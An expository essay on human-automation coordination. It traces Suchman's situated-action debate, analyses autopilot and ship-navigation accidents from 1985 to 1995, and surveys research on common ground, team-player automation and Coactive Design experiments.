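Suchman's claims about human action in general go well beyond what the tapes show. The help system's designers had adopted a view then common in cognitive science, that people's plans direct what they do and that understanding people therefore means recognizing their plans. Suchman argued that a plan is one of several resources people use while acting and does not determine what they do.

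Suchman's thesis opens with an anthropologist's comparison of two navigators. The European charts a course and steers to stay on it, while the navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off toward his objective and responds to the wind, waves and stars as he goes. He can point to his objective at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman held that all action is essentially like the Truk navigator's, even when people have a plan, because plans leave out details that people must deal with on the spot. A shopping list, for instance, covers what to buy but not which aisles to take or how to choose between brands.

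The dispute was sharpest over an example in Suchman's 1987 book, in which a canoeist plans a route down a set of rapids but, once in the water, abandons the plan and relies on skill. The psychologist Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, replied in *Situated Action* (1993) that experienced canoeists would find this extremely counterintuitive, and that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. They thought Suchman had mistaken plans for fixed sequences of actions. Most plans, they wrote, are strategies for choosing each action according to current information. A good plan for the rapids includes a rough route and ways to get back to it after avoiding a rock. They also pointed out that Suchman had conceded, on the same page as the example, that a plan may determine how the run begins.

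Vera and Simon's larger aim was to defend the idea that thinking consists of operations on symbols. They defined a symbol as a pattern that stands for something and gives a system access to information about it. Some writers on "situated action," the approach associated with Suchman, doubted that a symbol system could explain quick, skilled responses. Vera and Simon replied that a driver's response to a bend fits the simple rule "if the road curves left, turn left." Recognizing the curve takes elaborate processing, but the driver need not be conscious of any of it.

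Vera and Simon supported this argument with working programs, including Navlab, a driverless road vehicle, and a model of an expert player of the video game *Super Mario Bros. 3*. They made the same argument about Pengi, a program whose creators had presented it as an alternative to traditional symbols. Pengi played a video game by keeping track of things like "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me." Vera and Simon considered that a perfectly good symbol, even though it could refer to different bees at different times.

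Suchman (1993) replied in the same issue of *Cognitive Science* with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. Her 1987 book had already accepted that plans are part of practical action, but it treated them as a product of people's reasoning about what they do, not as the mechanism that generates action. She stood by her argument in the 2007 edition, where she wrote that prescriptive representations depend on forms of action they cannot fully specify. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, attacked the theory of symbols more directly, rejecting the hypothesis that structures in the brain are similar in kind to the symbols people write and read.

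Vera and Simon were more convincing on whether symbolic programs can respond to changing surroundings, because they could point to programs that did. They were also right that a plan can guide a canoeist in the middle of the rapids, which Suchman's strongest statements seem to deny. But their defense of plans does not solve the problem with the copier's help system, which already used a strategy in their sense. It had no fixed sequence of instructions and chose each one from the current state of the machine, but this state included very little of what the users were doing. Vera and Simon themselves wrote that if people lack the necessary knowledge or cannot perceive the necessary information, "the problems will not be solved and action will fail." The copier lacked the kind of information their canoeist got by seeing the rocks, since it had no sensor for the pages still in a user's hand.

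## Aircraft and ship automation, 1985 to 2000

The photocopier at PARC had a handful of sensors and could at worst waste paper and time. An airliner of the same period measured its own speed, height, attitude, engine power and fuel, and its autopilot could fly it for hours. Even with these better measurements, the automation had limited knowledge of its surroundings and of the crew's goals. Aircraft carry flight recorders, so when something went wrong, investigators could often establish to the second what the automation was responding to and what the crew was trying to do.

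### Autopilots that compensated silently

On February 19, 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The uneven thrust would have swung the nose to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to find out what was wrong. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, printed in 1990), Norman used the case to argue that people were blaming automation for problems caused by poor design.

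The autopilot had held the aircraft steady, as it was designed to do. It worked as a feedback loop, measuring the difference between the actual and desired state and moving the controls to reduce it. Such a loop does not flag unusually large corrections or track how long a correction has been growing. Bainbridge had already warned that automatic control can hide a failure in this way. Norman was interested in how the crew might have found out about the problem.

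His next case came from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which flight crews voluntarily report incidents. A three-engine aircraft had just leveled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer was feeding all three engines from tank 2 but noticed the level in tank 3 dropping. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing. While he was gone, the captain saw that the control wheel was off-center to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll because it was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The second officer returned and reported fuel streaming from the wing.

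A falling fuel gauge is normal in flight, and this one was alarming only because the second officer had set the valves to draw from a different tank. Norman thought that any competent programmer could write a check for this particular leak, or for an autopilot that was correcting more than usual. But the next failure would involve another system and a slightly different anomaly, and nobody knew how to write a check for the general case. McCarthy had run into the same difficulty with his rowboat example.

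Technically, both crews had the information they needed. These autopilots moved the pilots' own controls, so the turned wheel was in plain view. But the two pilots in the fuel-leak case did not notice it until the second officer's remark prompted them to look. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a Boeing 727 simulator at NASA. The second officer in the simulator also missed the turned wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident.

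Norman then proposed a thought experiment in which one captain hands control to the autopilot and another to the first officer, who flies by hand. Both captains have, in effect, automated the flying. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably mention it and wonder aloud what was happening, whereas the autopilot would keep correcting without alerting the captain. Norman concluded that the problem was the lack of feedback and conversation. He planned to test the idea in a formal experiment, so his account of how first officers behave was still only a plausible guess.

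### The captain who did not answer

Norman's third case is a reason to be careful with that guess. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, killing the captain and seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers. Automation played no part. The first officer said that the approach was too low, but the captain did not reply. The captain was incapacitated, possibly already dead from a heart attack. But he was the airline's president, had just hired the first officer, often flew low and rarely answered such calls, so his silence did not seem unusual.

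In a United Airlines simulator study, captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize and correct the problem.

Norman used the Cape Cod crash to show that crews can lose track of a situation without any automation, and it supports his argument about feedback. It fits less well with his other thesis, that automation of intermediate intelligence is the worst kind. He argued that the systems of the time were powerful enough to take over people's work but not to handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a colleague would, so designers should make them either less intelligent or more so. Greater intelligence would not have solved either of the crew's problems in the crash. The captain had all the intelligence a cockpit partner could need, but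 he didn't answer calls even before he fell ill. The first officer could have noticed the steep descent and high airspeed, but social pressure discouraged him from challenging his employer.

The thesis holds up better as a claim about authority. The 747's autopilot had enough authority to mask a failing engine but no way to show the crew what it was doing. A cruder autopilot would have let the nose swing early, while the crew still had time to investigate. With little added intelligence, the autopilot could also have displayed its growing correction. Deciding when to interrupt people is harder. Norman pointed out that cockpits already had too many alarms, each set off by a single threshold, and that attempts at richer feedback tended to produce a nagging "back-seat driver." He admitted that nobody yet knew how to do it well.

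### When is an aircraft on the ground?

An airliner has three main ways of slowing down after it lands. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forward, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could cause a crash, so the computers of the Airbus A320 kept them closed until certain measurements indicated a landing. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

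- The ground spoilers opened if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers opened only if both shock absorbers were compressed.
- The wheel brakes worked only once the wheels on both legs were turning fast enough. The report gives the threshold in one place as 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated, and in another as 72 knots.

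On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa A320 with 70 people on board approached Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. Earlier crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than usual, as their airline's manual allowed. The tower reported wind from ahead and to the right, but its data were out of date. By the time they landed, the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot held the right wing low to counter the crosswind.

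The right wheels touched down 770 meters along a 2,800-meter runway. The left shock absorber did not register contact until nine seconds and 755 meters later. Until then the landing met none of the conditions, because each required both sides. The pilot pressed the brakes, found that they did not work and asked the other pilot to help. Once the left shock absorber had compressed, the spoilers took two seconds to open fully, the wheel brakes began to work after about four, and the reversers reached full power after five. Water on the runway then reduced the tires' grip. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 meters beyond the end. One pilot and one passenger died.

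A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the aircraft had begun braking at first contact, with the average deceleration it achieved later, it would have stopped about 100 meters before the end of the runway. Slightly deeper water could have eliminated that margin.

The rule for the spoilers was also circular. Spoilers help put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, but the weight condition did not let them open until the landing gear legs were already carrying 12,600 kilograms, about a fifth of the aircraft's weight. At such a high speed, the wings were still holding much of the aircraft up. Wheel speed could also trigger the spoilers, but this required wheels on both sides to be spinning, and the left ones were barely touching the runway, if at all.

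The computers' model distinguished an aircraft in flight from one on the ground. It had no category for an aircraft that had landed on its right wheels and was running out of runway, and it did not include the length of runway left or the water on it. The sensors on the legs were not at fault. Two compressed legs were a sensible substitute for "safe to brake" in ordinary landings, much as Jim's set speed was for his wishes on the highway.

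The commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and named the design as a factor that limited their use of the brakes. The crew had good evidence that they should not land, because a display in front of them showed the tailwind, and they could still have climbed away after touching down. But they wrongly believed that both sides were down, and they had no way to override the lockout. The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override. Without one, the designers' list of conditions has to cover every landing in which a crew might need to stop.

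### Seventeen miles off course

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot took the ship's position from a satellite (GPS) receiver and steered along a programmed track, correcting for wind and current. About an hour after departure, the cable came loose from the receiver's antenna. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using speed and compass heading. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket after 34 hours, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. It had drifted at an average of only half a knot. Nobody was hurt,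 but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

The receiver had detected the problem. It chirped for one second, showed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen, and marked the positions it sent as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to read that mark. The autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had assumed that any device identified as a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions, and would leave the fields blank if it had none. Raytheon had designed the receiver to send estimated positions under the same identification and to flag them. During the ship's construction, STN Atlas learned that Loran-C, a radio navigation system, would back up the satellite receiver, but nobody told the company that the receiver would switch to dead reckoning.

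The autopilot also had an alarm for bad position data. It kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud warning if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 meters. In normal operation, the alarm depended on this comparison:

difference = satellite position − estimated position

After the cable came loose, the receiver was sending an estimate too:

difference = estimated position − estimated position ≈ 0

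Both estimates used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. Such a check works only if the two figures come from independent sources. The officers' check had the same flaw. Every hour they marked the ship's position on a paper chart, as the captain required, but they copied the coordinates from the satellite receiver, so the chart always matched the autopilot's display.

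The officers also had a working Loran-C receiver, which would have shown the error. The depth alarm, which they normally set to 3 meters at sea, was still at its harbor setting of zero. According to the NTSB, the alarm might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding if it had been set correctly.

The chief officer expected a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, but he took it for the buoy because the satellite receiver showed the ship on its track. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles away. The second officer took over at 8 p.m. When lookouts reported red lights to port soon after 8:30, he acknowledged the report and did nothing. He never found the next buoy but told the captain he had, reasoning that the ship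 was on track and the radar had perhaps missed it. Shortly after 10 p.m. a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and he again did nothing.

The second officer's false report is hard to excuse, but the crew's reliance on the alarm is easier to understand. Earlier interruptions in the satellite signal had usually set off the alarm and made the map on the radar screen jump about, so the crew had come to take a quiet alarm and a steady map as signs that the position was good. The NTSB called this "primary/backup inversion," a term from the human factors researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. It means that people come to depend on a backup warning instead of the indicator they are supposed to monitor, which in this case was the small "DR."

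The crew on the bridge wanted the ship to follow the same track that the autopilot was set to follow, so they had no reason to work against it. This is one reason the breakdown could go on for 34 hours, since a struggle over the controls would have drawn attention much sooner.

### A landing and a climb at the same time

Such a struggle occurred on April 26, 1994, as a China Airlines Airbus A300 with 271 people on board approached Nagoya, Japan, at night. The first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally tripped the "go lever." This lever starts a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. In its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission used the flight recorders to reconstruct the next 100 seconds.

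Two surfaces on the tail raise and lower the nose of an A300. The pilots' control wheels move the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the horizontal stabilizer. The stabilizer, which is about three times as large as the elevator, can also tilt. When the autopilot was on, it could move both. A pilot who pushed the wheel hard enough could override the autopilot's control of the elevator, but the autopilot still controlled the stabilizer.

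| Seconds after the lever | Crew | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer trips the go lever at about 1,070 feet | Thrust increases and go-around mode begins |
| 13 | The crew engages both autopilots; the first officer keeps pushing the wheel forward to descend | The autopilots start tilting the stabilizer to raise the nose |
| 31 | The first officer is still pushing | The stabilizer is close to its nose-up limit |
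| 43 | The crew disconnects the autopilots | The stabilizer stays where it is |
| 52 | The approach continues, with falling speed | Stall protection adds thrust, which raises the nose further |
| 57 | The captain takes over at about 510 feet and pushes the wheel almost to its limit | |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust | The aircraft climbs steeply and loses speed |
| 86 | | The aircraft has stalled at about 1,730 feet and begins to dive |
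| 100 | | The aircraft hits the ground |

The crash killed 264 people. For 30 seconds the first officer had been trying to land while the autopilots were flying a go-around, a climb away from the runway. When he pushed the nose down, the aircraft left the go-around path, so the autopilots tilted the stabilizer further to bring the nose back up. That increased the force he had to overcome, and he pushed harder. The two inputs partly canceled each other, so the aircraft kept descending toward the runway while the stabilizer moved to an extreme position.

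The autopilots had no information about the pilot's goal except the mode, which he had selected by accident. His push on the wheel was good evidence that he wanted something else, and the system could use such evidence. According to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, a push of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in landing and go-around modes. A human pilot who felt a colleague pushing that hard would have let go or asked what he was doing.

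Airbus had included the override so that pilots could resist a malfunctioning autopilot. But its manual prohibited them from overriding an autopilot that was working normally and gave no criteria for telling the two apart. The commission thought pilots could find this contradictory.

The crew also had little chance of noticing the stabilizer move. Its position indicators and the trim wheels that turned with it were on the center pedestal, outside the pilots' normal view, and the cockpit was dark. During development, the A300-600 had an audible warning of stabilizer movement in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive use of the warning during the last moments of automatic landings, and Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was in command. This eliminated a nuisance of the kind Norman had complained about, but it also took away the only signal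 that did not depend on where the pilots were looking.

Airbus already knew of incidents in which the pilots' control inputs had opposed the autopilot's. They involved an A300 in 1985, another A300 at Helsinki in 1989 and an A310 at Moscow in 1991. At Moscow the nose rose to about 88 degrees, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and dived four times before the crew recovered it. In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a modification that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing on the controls with a force of 15 kilograms. Airbus classed the modification as "recommended," and China Airlines decided to delay it until the flight computers needed repair. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the extreme stabilizer setting at Nagoya.

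On September 13, 1993, seven months before the Nagoya crash, an Air France 747 was landing in Tahiti when its automatic system started a go-around. The pilot resisted the increase in thrust by holding the throttles back by hand and continued the landing, but the lever for the left outer engine slipped from his grip, and that engine went to full forward thrust. The aircraft swerved off the runway into a lagoon, and four people had minor injuries.

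Accounts of the Japanese inquiry into the Nagoya crash also differ in emphasis. The FAA describes the inquiry as focusing mainly on crew error, while FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines* reported that the inquiry found fault with the design of the flight-control computers as well as with the pilots and their training. The details support the broader reading, because although the first officer's mistakes started the sequence, three other crews had ended up in the same kind of conflict with the same family of autopilots.

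### Mode awareness and automation surprise

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a given input. Pilots with good mode awareness know which mode is active, what the automation will do in it and how to get out of it. At Nagoya the captain knew the aircraft was in go-around mode and twice cautioned the first officer about it, but neither of them got the aircraft out of that mode.

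Cancelling a go-around was not easy. Pressing the landing mode button, an obvious choice for someone trying to land, did not do it. The manual's procedure was to select a new vertical mode. This cleared the words "go around" from the display, but part of the function remained active until the pilot also selected a new lateral mode. The manual did not explain that, so even a careful reader could have believed that the go-around was over.

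Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who used surveys and flight simulators to study how well airline pilots kept track of modes, helped establish the term "automation surprise" for an event in which automation does something its users did not expect or fails to do something they did. When the captain at Nagoya took the controls, the force pushing back surprised him because he did not know the stabilizer's position. The Moscow crew believed the autopilot was still on after it had disconnected. The pilot at Warsaw was surprised when he pressed the brakes and nothing happened.

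In *Behind Human Error* (1994), Woods, Johannesen, Sarter and colleagues treated mode errors as errors by designers. They discussed four kinds of countermeasure: better mental models for operators, better feedback, "forcing functions" that constrain what people can do, and better coordination between people and machines. Each applies in some way to the Nagoya crash. Training could have covered how a go-around mode ends, and an audible warning could have alerted the pilots that the stabilizer was moving. The autopilot could have been designed not to engage while a pilot was pushing on the controls, or to treat the push as a signal to disengage.

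The same report warned that knowing the outcome of an accident distorts people's judgment of the decisions that led to it. The red lights that the lookouts on the *Royal Majesty* saw are obviously Nantucket's radio towers to anyone who knows where the ship was. Hindsight also distorts judgments of designers. An engineer who left the 15-kilogram disconnect out of go-around mode did not know that a crash at Nagoya would follow, although the danger was no longer hard to foresee after the incident in Helsinki.

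### What regulators changed

France's aviation authority made the autopilot modification mandatory in August 1994, and the FAA followed in November, giving US operators 60 days to install it. The National Transportation Safety Board asked the FAA to go further and require these autopilots to disconnect at any altitude and in any mode when a pilot applies a specified force to the controls. It also asked for a noticeable alert to the crew whenever the stabilizer moves, regardless of the cause.

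The FAA also set up a human factors team in 1994, with experts from its own staff, the European aviation authorities and universities. The team was to examine how crews interacted with the automation in all current airliner types, and to look beyond the label "flight crew error" to design, training, operations and regulation. According to the FAA, the team's 1996 report identified three problems with autopilots. Pilots and autopilots could together put an aircraft dangerously out of trim, as at Nagoya. Autopilots could produce hazardous speeds and attempt maneuvers that a pilot would not expect. Flight manuals did not explain well enough what autopilots could and could not do.

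A better manual can fix only the last of these. In 1999 the FAA issued a policy on how it would evaluate autopilots before approving them, and it later revised the underlying regulation. It did not propose a broader rule, meant to ensure that cockpit equipment allows crews to detect and manage their own errors, until 2011. Even so, an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX later moved the stabilizer against its pilots' efforts.

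### Falling accident rates

Aviation safety was improving despite these cases. Norman wrote in 1989 that the accident rate of modern aircraft had been falling for years, in close correlation with the introduction of advanced controls and automation, and that most people thought automation was the reason. He also credited it with saving fuel and keeping flights on schedule in bad weather. He therefore wanted to improve automation rather than remove it.

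The correlation does not establish how much of the improvement came from automation, because engines, training and air traffic control were changing over the same years. Accident reports are good evidence of how a gap in a machine's knowledge leads to an accident. But they can't reliably show whether passengers would be safer without the machine, because investigators write a report when an autopilot reaches the limit of its corrections, not when it makes a correction and the flight lands safely.

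Better reliability can also make the remaining failures harder to catch. The NTSB suggested that the officers of the *Royal Majesty* may have stopped comparing two sources of position data because the satellite receiver had performed well enough for three and a half years. They would have gained nothing by checking for most of that time.

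## What a machine would need to know to work as a partner, 1991 to 2014

People who work together check on one another, mostly in passing and with little effort. Around 1990 the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues were developing an account of how people do this in conversation. Researchers who had studied cockpit automation later used that account to describe what a machine would have to know, show and accept before people could work with it as they do with a colleague.

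### How speakers check that a listener has understood

The central idea is common ground, which Clark and Brennan (1991) define in *Grounding in Communication* as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. "Mutual" means each person has the knowledge and can count on the other having it. If Alan complains to Barbara about his "dogs," both have to take the word to mean his feet.

Saying something does not by itself add it to common ground. In a recorded conversation, Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?" He says "yeah," and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it. They divide each contribution into a presentation, in which the speaker says something, and an acceptance, in which the listener gives evidence of understanding. Until then, the speaker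 can't tell whether the listener missed the remark, noticed it without catching the words, or caught the words without grasping the meaning.

A listener's attention is evidence of understanding, and so is a nod or an "uh huh." A reply is more informative because it shows how the listener took the remark. In a comic exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, a woman asks Chico Marx where she can get hold of him, and he warns her that he is ticklish, so she immediately rephrases the question. New users of the PARC photocopier treated the machine's responses the same way, taking each new instruction as proof that their last step was right.

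Speakers stop checking once they believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, a threshold Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. Someone taking down a book's identification number repeats it back, while a nod is enough for gossip. People also try to keep their combined effort low. A speaker who can't think of a word may leave a gap for the listener to fill, because that is quicker than composing a perfect sentence. This works only if the listener can help fix the problem, and the flight computers of the time gave pilots little such help.

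### Four requirements and ten challenges

Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that many automated systems performed adequately only because people were resourceful enough to cope with "uncommunicative and uncooperative" machines. They wanted designers to build in observability and directability from the beginning. Observability is how easily people can see what the automation is doing and will do next. Directability is how easily they can redirect it when they see a need. The A300 that crashed at Nagoya was poor in both respects, because its pilots could not easily see the stabilizer move or cancel the go-around.

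Gary Klein, who studied decision making, and colleagues including Feltovich and David Woods made these properties part of a wider theory in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004). Besides conversation, they looked at relay races, highway traffic and the coaching of high school football teams. They concluded that people in a joint activity need common ground and must be able to predict and redirect one another. People also need an agreement to work together, often unspoken, which Klein and his colleagues called the Basic Compact.

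One of their examples is a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who does. Alice has to drive differently from usual, without running lights or taking a complicated shortcut. Suppose a friend arranged the convoy and Bob isn't sure Alice agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may reasonably but wrongly conclude that she is lost, and give up. If he takes a wrong turn, she may make a similarly reasonable mistake, thinking he knows the way from there, and drive home.

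The Basic Compact requires anyone who drops out to tell the others. Drivers rushing someone to a hospital may turn on their emergency blinkers to warn others that they won't follow the usual rules. On the *Royal Majesty*, the satellite receiver signaled that it had stopped using satellite positions, but neither the officers nor the autopilot picked up the signal.

Klein's group turned these requirements into ten challenges for designers, two of which concern what a machine must know. It needs a model of what the people are trying to do and how the work is going, including whether they are in difficulty or have changed their plan. It also has to interpret their signals, such as a pause or a sudden hurry. Few software agents of 2004 could do this in any depth. Web services could find the fastest route or one that avoided highways, for example, but not the least confusing route, because that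 depends on what the traveler already knows of the area and which landmarks he would recognize. A language-model assistant can now ask him about both.

Three more challenges are making a machine's actions predictable, making its current state and intentions visible, and helping people notice important changes without overwhelming them with messages. Putting information on a screen doesn't guarantee that anyone has taken it in. At an Army exercise that Klein's group observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he had to establish common ground himself by calling to make sure.

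The other five concern what a machine must accept:

- It has to take on the obligations of the Basic Compact, including the obligation to signal when it can't do its part.
- People must be able to direct it.
- Its goals must be open to negotiation when the situation changes.
- It has to treat any plan as provisional, because the people may need to revise it partway through.
- It has to help keep down the time and effort that coordination takes.

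The group favored directing software agents through "policies," limits on an agent's actions that people can change while the agent is running. A separate mechanism enforces these limits, so they also constrain an agent with faulty code.

Progress on one challenge can make another harder. An agent that adapts to its operator's habits is less predictable, and the operator may be reluctant to adapt in return. Each extra signal also takes up some of the attention that designers are trying to save. The group offered the list partly as a research agenda and did not indicate which challenges would prevent the most accidents if met. They thought no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the agreements people make with one another. At best, they wrote, agents might someday join a team as a young child or a novice can.

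### How people lose common ground without noticing

Klein and colleagues described a kind of breakdown that recurred in the incidents they studied. In one example, from a flight simulation, an airline crew faced a leak in one wing's fuel tank but suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make that wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying by hand, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, which suggested that the gauge was at fault, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

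In fact the aircraft was handling badly. When the crew later watched the videotape, the captain and the flight engineer thought that answer was to blame. The first officer asked to see the tape again and defended himself. He said he had been so busy keeping the aircraft level that he had lost track of the discussion, and he had assumed the others knew about the leak. Since he had managed to keep it level, he did not think he was having trouble.

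The breakdown has four steps:

1. One person assumes that another knows something. The captain assumed that the first officer knew why he was asking.
2. The other person doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he is supposed to.
3. He therefore doesn't ask about it. The first officer had no reason to ask what kind of trouble the captain meant.
4. The first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation. The captain heard a plain no and treated it as a report on the aircraft's balance.

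From then on, the first person interprets everything the other does in light of the mistake, so the misunderstanding tends to grow until something happens that neither can explain.

Klein and colleagues traced the problem to inferences about how far a listener has got in processing a message. The listener has to attend to the message, perceive its content, understand it and act on it. If he acts on it appropriately, he has almost certainly understood it. Inferring that he understood it because he heard it is risky, since someone can hear a question clearly without understanding its purpose.

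This case also weakens Norman's guess that a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would mention it. Here a person flew a lopsided aircraft by hand, said nothing about it, and gave a misleading answer when his captain asked. Compensating for the leak took up the attention he would have needed to report it. An autopilot doesn't have that problem, so in principle it could report a growing correction better than a person could.

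Klein and colleagues doubted that reading messages back would be much of a remedy in general. People are likely to spell out how they have understood a request only when they are unsure of it, and then they can ask. In another of their cases, a colleague nearly left to give a talk in Vienna without the exercise materials, because one person took "presentation" to mean the slides alone. They concluded that explaining the purpose of the request would have been the best protection. The captain could likewise have said that he was checking for a heavy wing.

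Pilots can lose common ground with a flight computer in much the same way. In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, pilots programmed an approach to one runway, including altitude limits at several points. Air traffic control then switched them to the parallel runway. The limits still applied, and a human copilot would have kept to them, but the computer deleted them when the pilot entered the new runway. The only clue was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Of the 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, 12 realized too late to stop the aircraft from violating the limits, and only two kept to the clearance.

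The photocopier had the opposite fault, because its program kept treating the document as bound after the users had made loose sheets. Making old entries expire would have helped those users, but the pilots were surprised when theirs expired. A designer has to know why the user made each entry to decide which ones should survive a change. The altitude limits did not depend on the choice of runway, but the computer's model contained no record of that.

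### Designing for each subtask

The ten challenges describe a good partner, but they don't specify what an engineer should build. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposed a method for working that out. Designers break a job into subtasks and list the abilities each one requires. For every subtask, they rate whether the person or the machine could do it alone, and whether the other could help. Then they choose which kinds of help to support, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct to make that help possible.

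Some help is necessary, as when a robot can't open a door. Other help is optional, such as a warning or a progress report, and Johnson and colleagues thought great teams often differed from good ones in how they handled it. A small pilot study in their earlier paper, also called *Coactive Design*, gave this idea some early support. Twelve people in teams of various sizes collected colored blocks from rooms in a simulated building. About 60 percent of what they said to one another was progress updates and reports of where blocks were, neither of which they needed to finish the task.

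Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that Terrence Fong described in a 2001 thesis. The robot could steer around obstacles but was not fully reliable at judging whether it could drive through them. Its remote operator could judge this better. The middle row of the table follows Johnson and colleagues' analysis, and the other two rows are illustrative.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Observe | Predict | Direct |
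|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an obstacle | The robot; the operator only through the robot's camera | The operator must see the camera image | The operator must know when the robot will send one | The operator can request another view |
| Judge whether it is passable | The robot, unreliably; the operator can help | The operator must see the obstacle | The robot must ask before going on | The operator's answer must change what the robot does |
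| Drive through or around | The robot | The operator must see the robot's position | The robot must display its path before moving | The operator can stop it or change the path |

Fong met the requirements in the middle row with a handheld computer. When the robot was unsure, the screen displayed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot made the decision itself. This kept the robot moving, but it could also take the decision from an operator who was still studying the picture.

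Each remedy can create a new requirement. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a blind person who gets a guide dog. The dog finds a safe path, but its owner now needs a way to control where it goes. Designers therefore have to go through the table again after each change.

### More autonomy without more coordination

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports a controlled experiment on what happens when designers leave this work out. The experiment used the same block-collecting game but paired each of 24 students with a software agent. Each pair had to deliver blocks from nine rooms in a set order of colors. Neither partner could see the other, or any blocks outside the room it was in.

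Every student played at four levels of agent autonomy. At the lowest, the student ordered each step, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The second level combined some steps into single commands. At the third, the student could tell the agent to find a color, and the agent chose where to look. At the highest, the student only had to tell it to achieve the goal. The agent carried out its own tasks without error and remembered everything it had seen, but it reported only that it had completed a task. It didn't report where it had seen blocks or what it was about to do.

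As the agent's autonomy increased, the students found it less demanding to work with, but they had more trouble keeping track of what it was doing and would do next. Both trends were very unlikely to be due to chance. The test scores were 34.2 for the burden and 49.7 for the loss of awareness, and 7.8 would have been significant.

The errors fit this pattern. At the highest level, the student and the agent sometimes carried blocks of the same color when the team needed only one, which almost never happened at the other levels. The agent also blocked the student's way into rooms far more often at this level. Over the whole experiment, the agent lost no blocks and the students lost ten, by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. Students lost five at the highest level and three at the lowest, where giving constant orders probably distracted them.

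The effect on speed is much less certain. Average completion times were longer at the highest level, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant. Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical duplicated effort wasted about 30 seconds. The researchers also point out that the highest level was not the fastest for 20 of the 24 students (83 percent), but with four levels, chance alone would produce 18 (75 percent).

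The experiment is good evidence that an agent can do its own work perfectly and still be a confusing partner. It can't show that Coactive Design fixes the problem, because no version of the agent shared what it had seen or planned.

### A robot, a hose and a contest

The Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, was a stronger test of the method. Twenty-six teams from eight countries controlled a simulated humanoid robot in a disaster scenario. The robot had to drive a car, cross mud, hills and debris, connect a hose to a spigot, and turn on a valve. To encourage autonomy, DARPA delayed communications by at least half a second and penalized teams for sending a lot of data. Johnson's team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, accepted the penalty and designed for a robot and an operator working together.

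The robot could not recognize the hose, so the team had the operator, who could recognize it easily, drag a virtual hose onto the real one in the robot's camera image. This gave the robot the hose's location. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose visibly slid away from the real one, and the operator dragged it back. Before an arm moved, a virtual arm showed the planned position, green if the robot could reach it and red if it could not.

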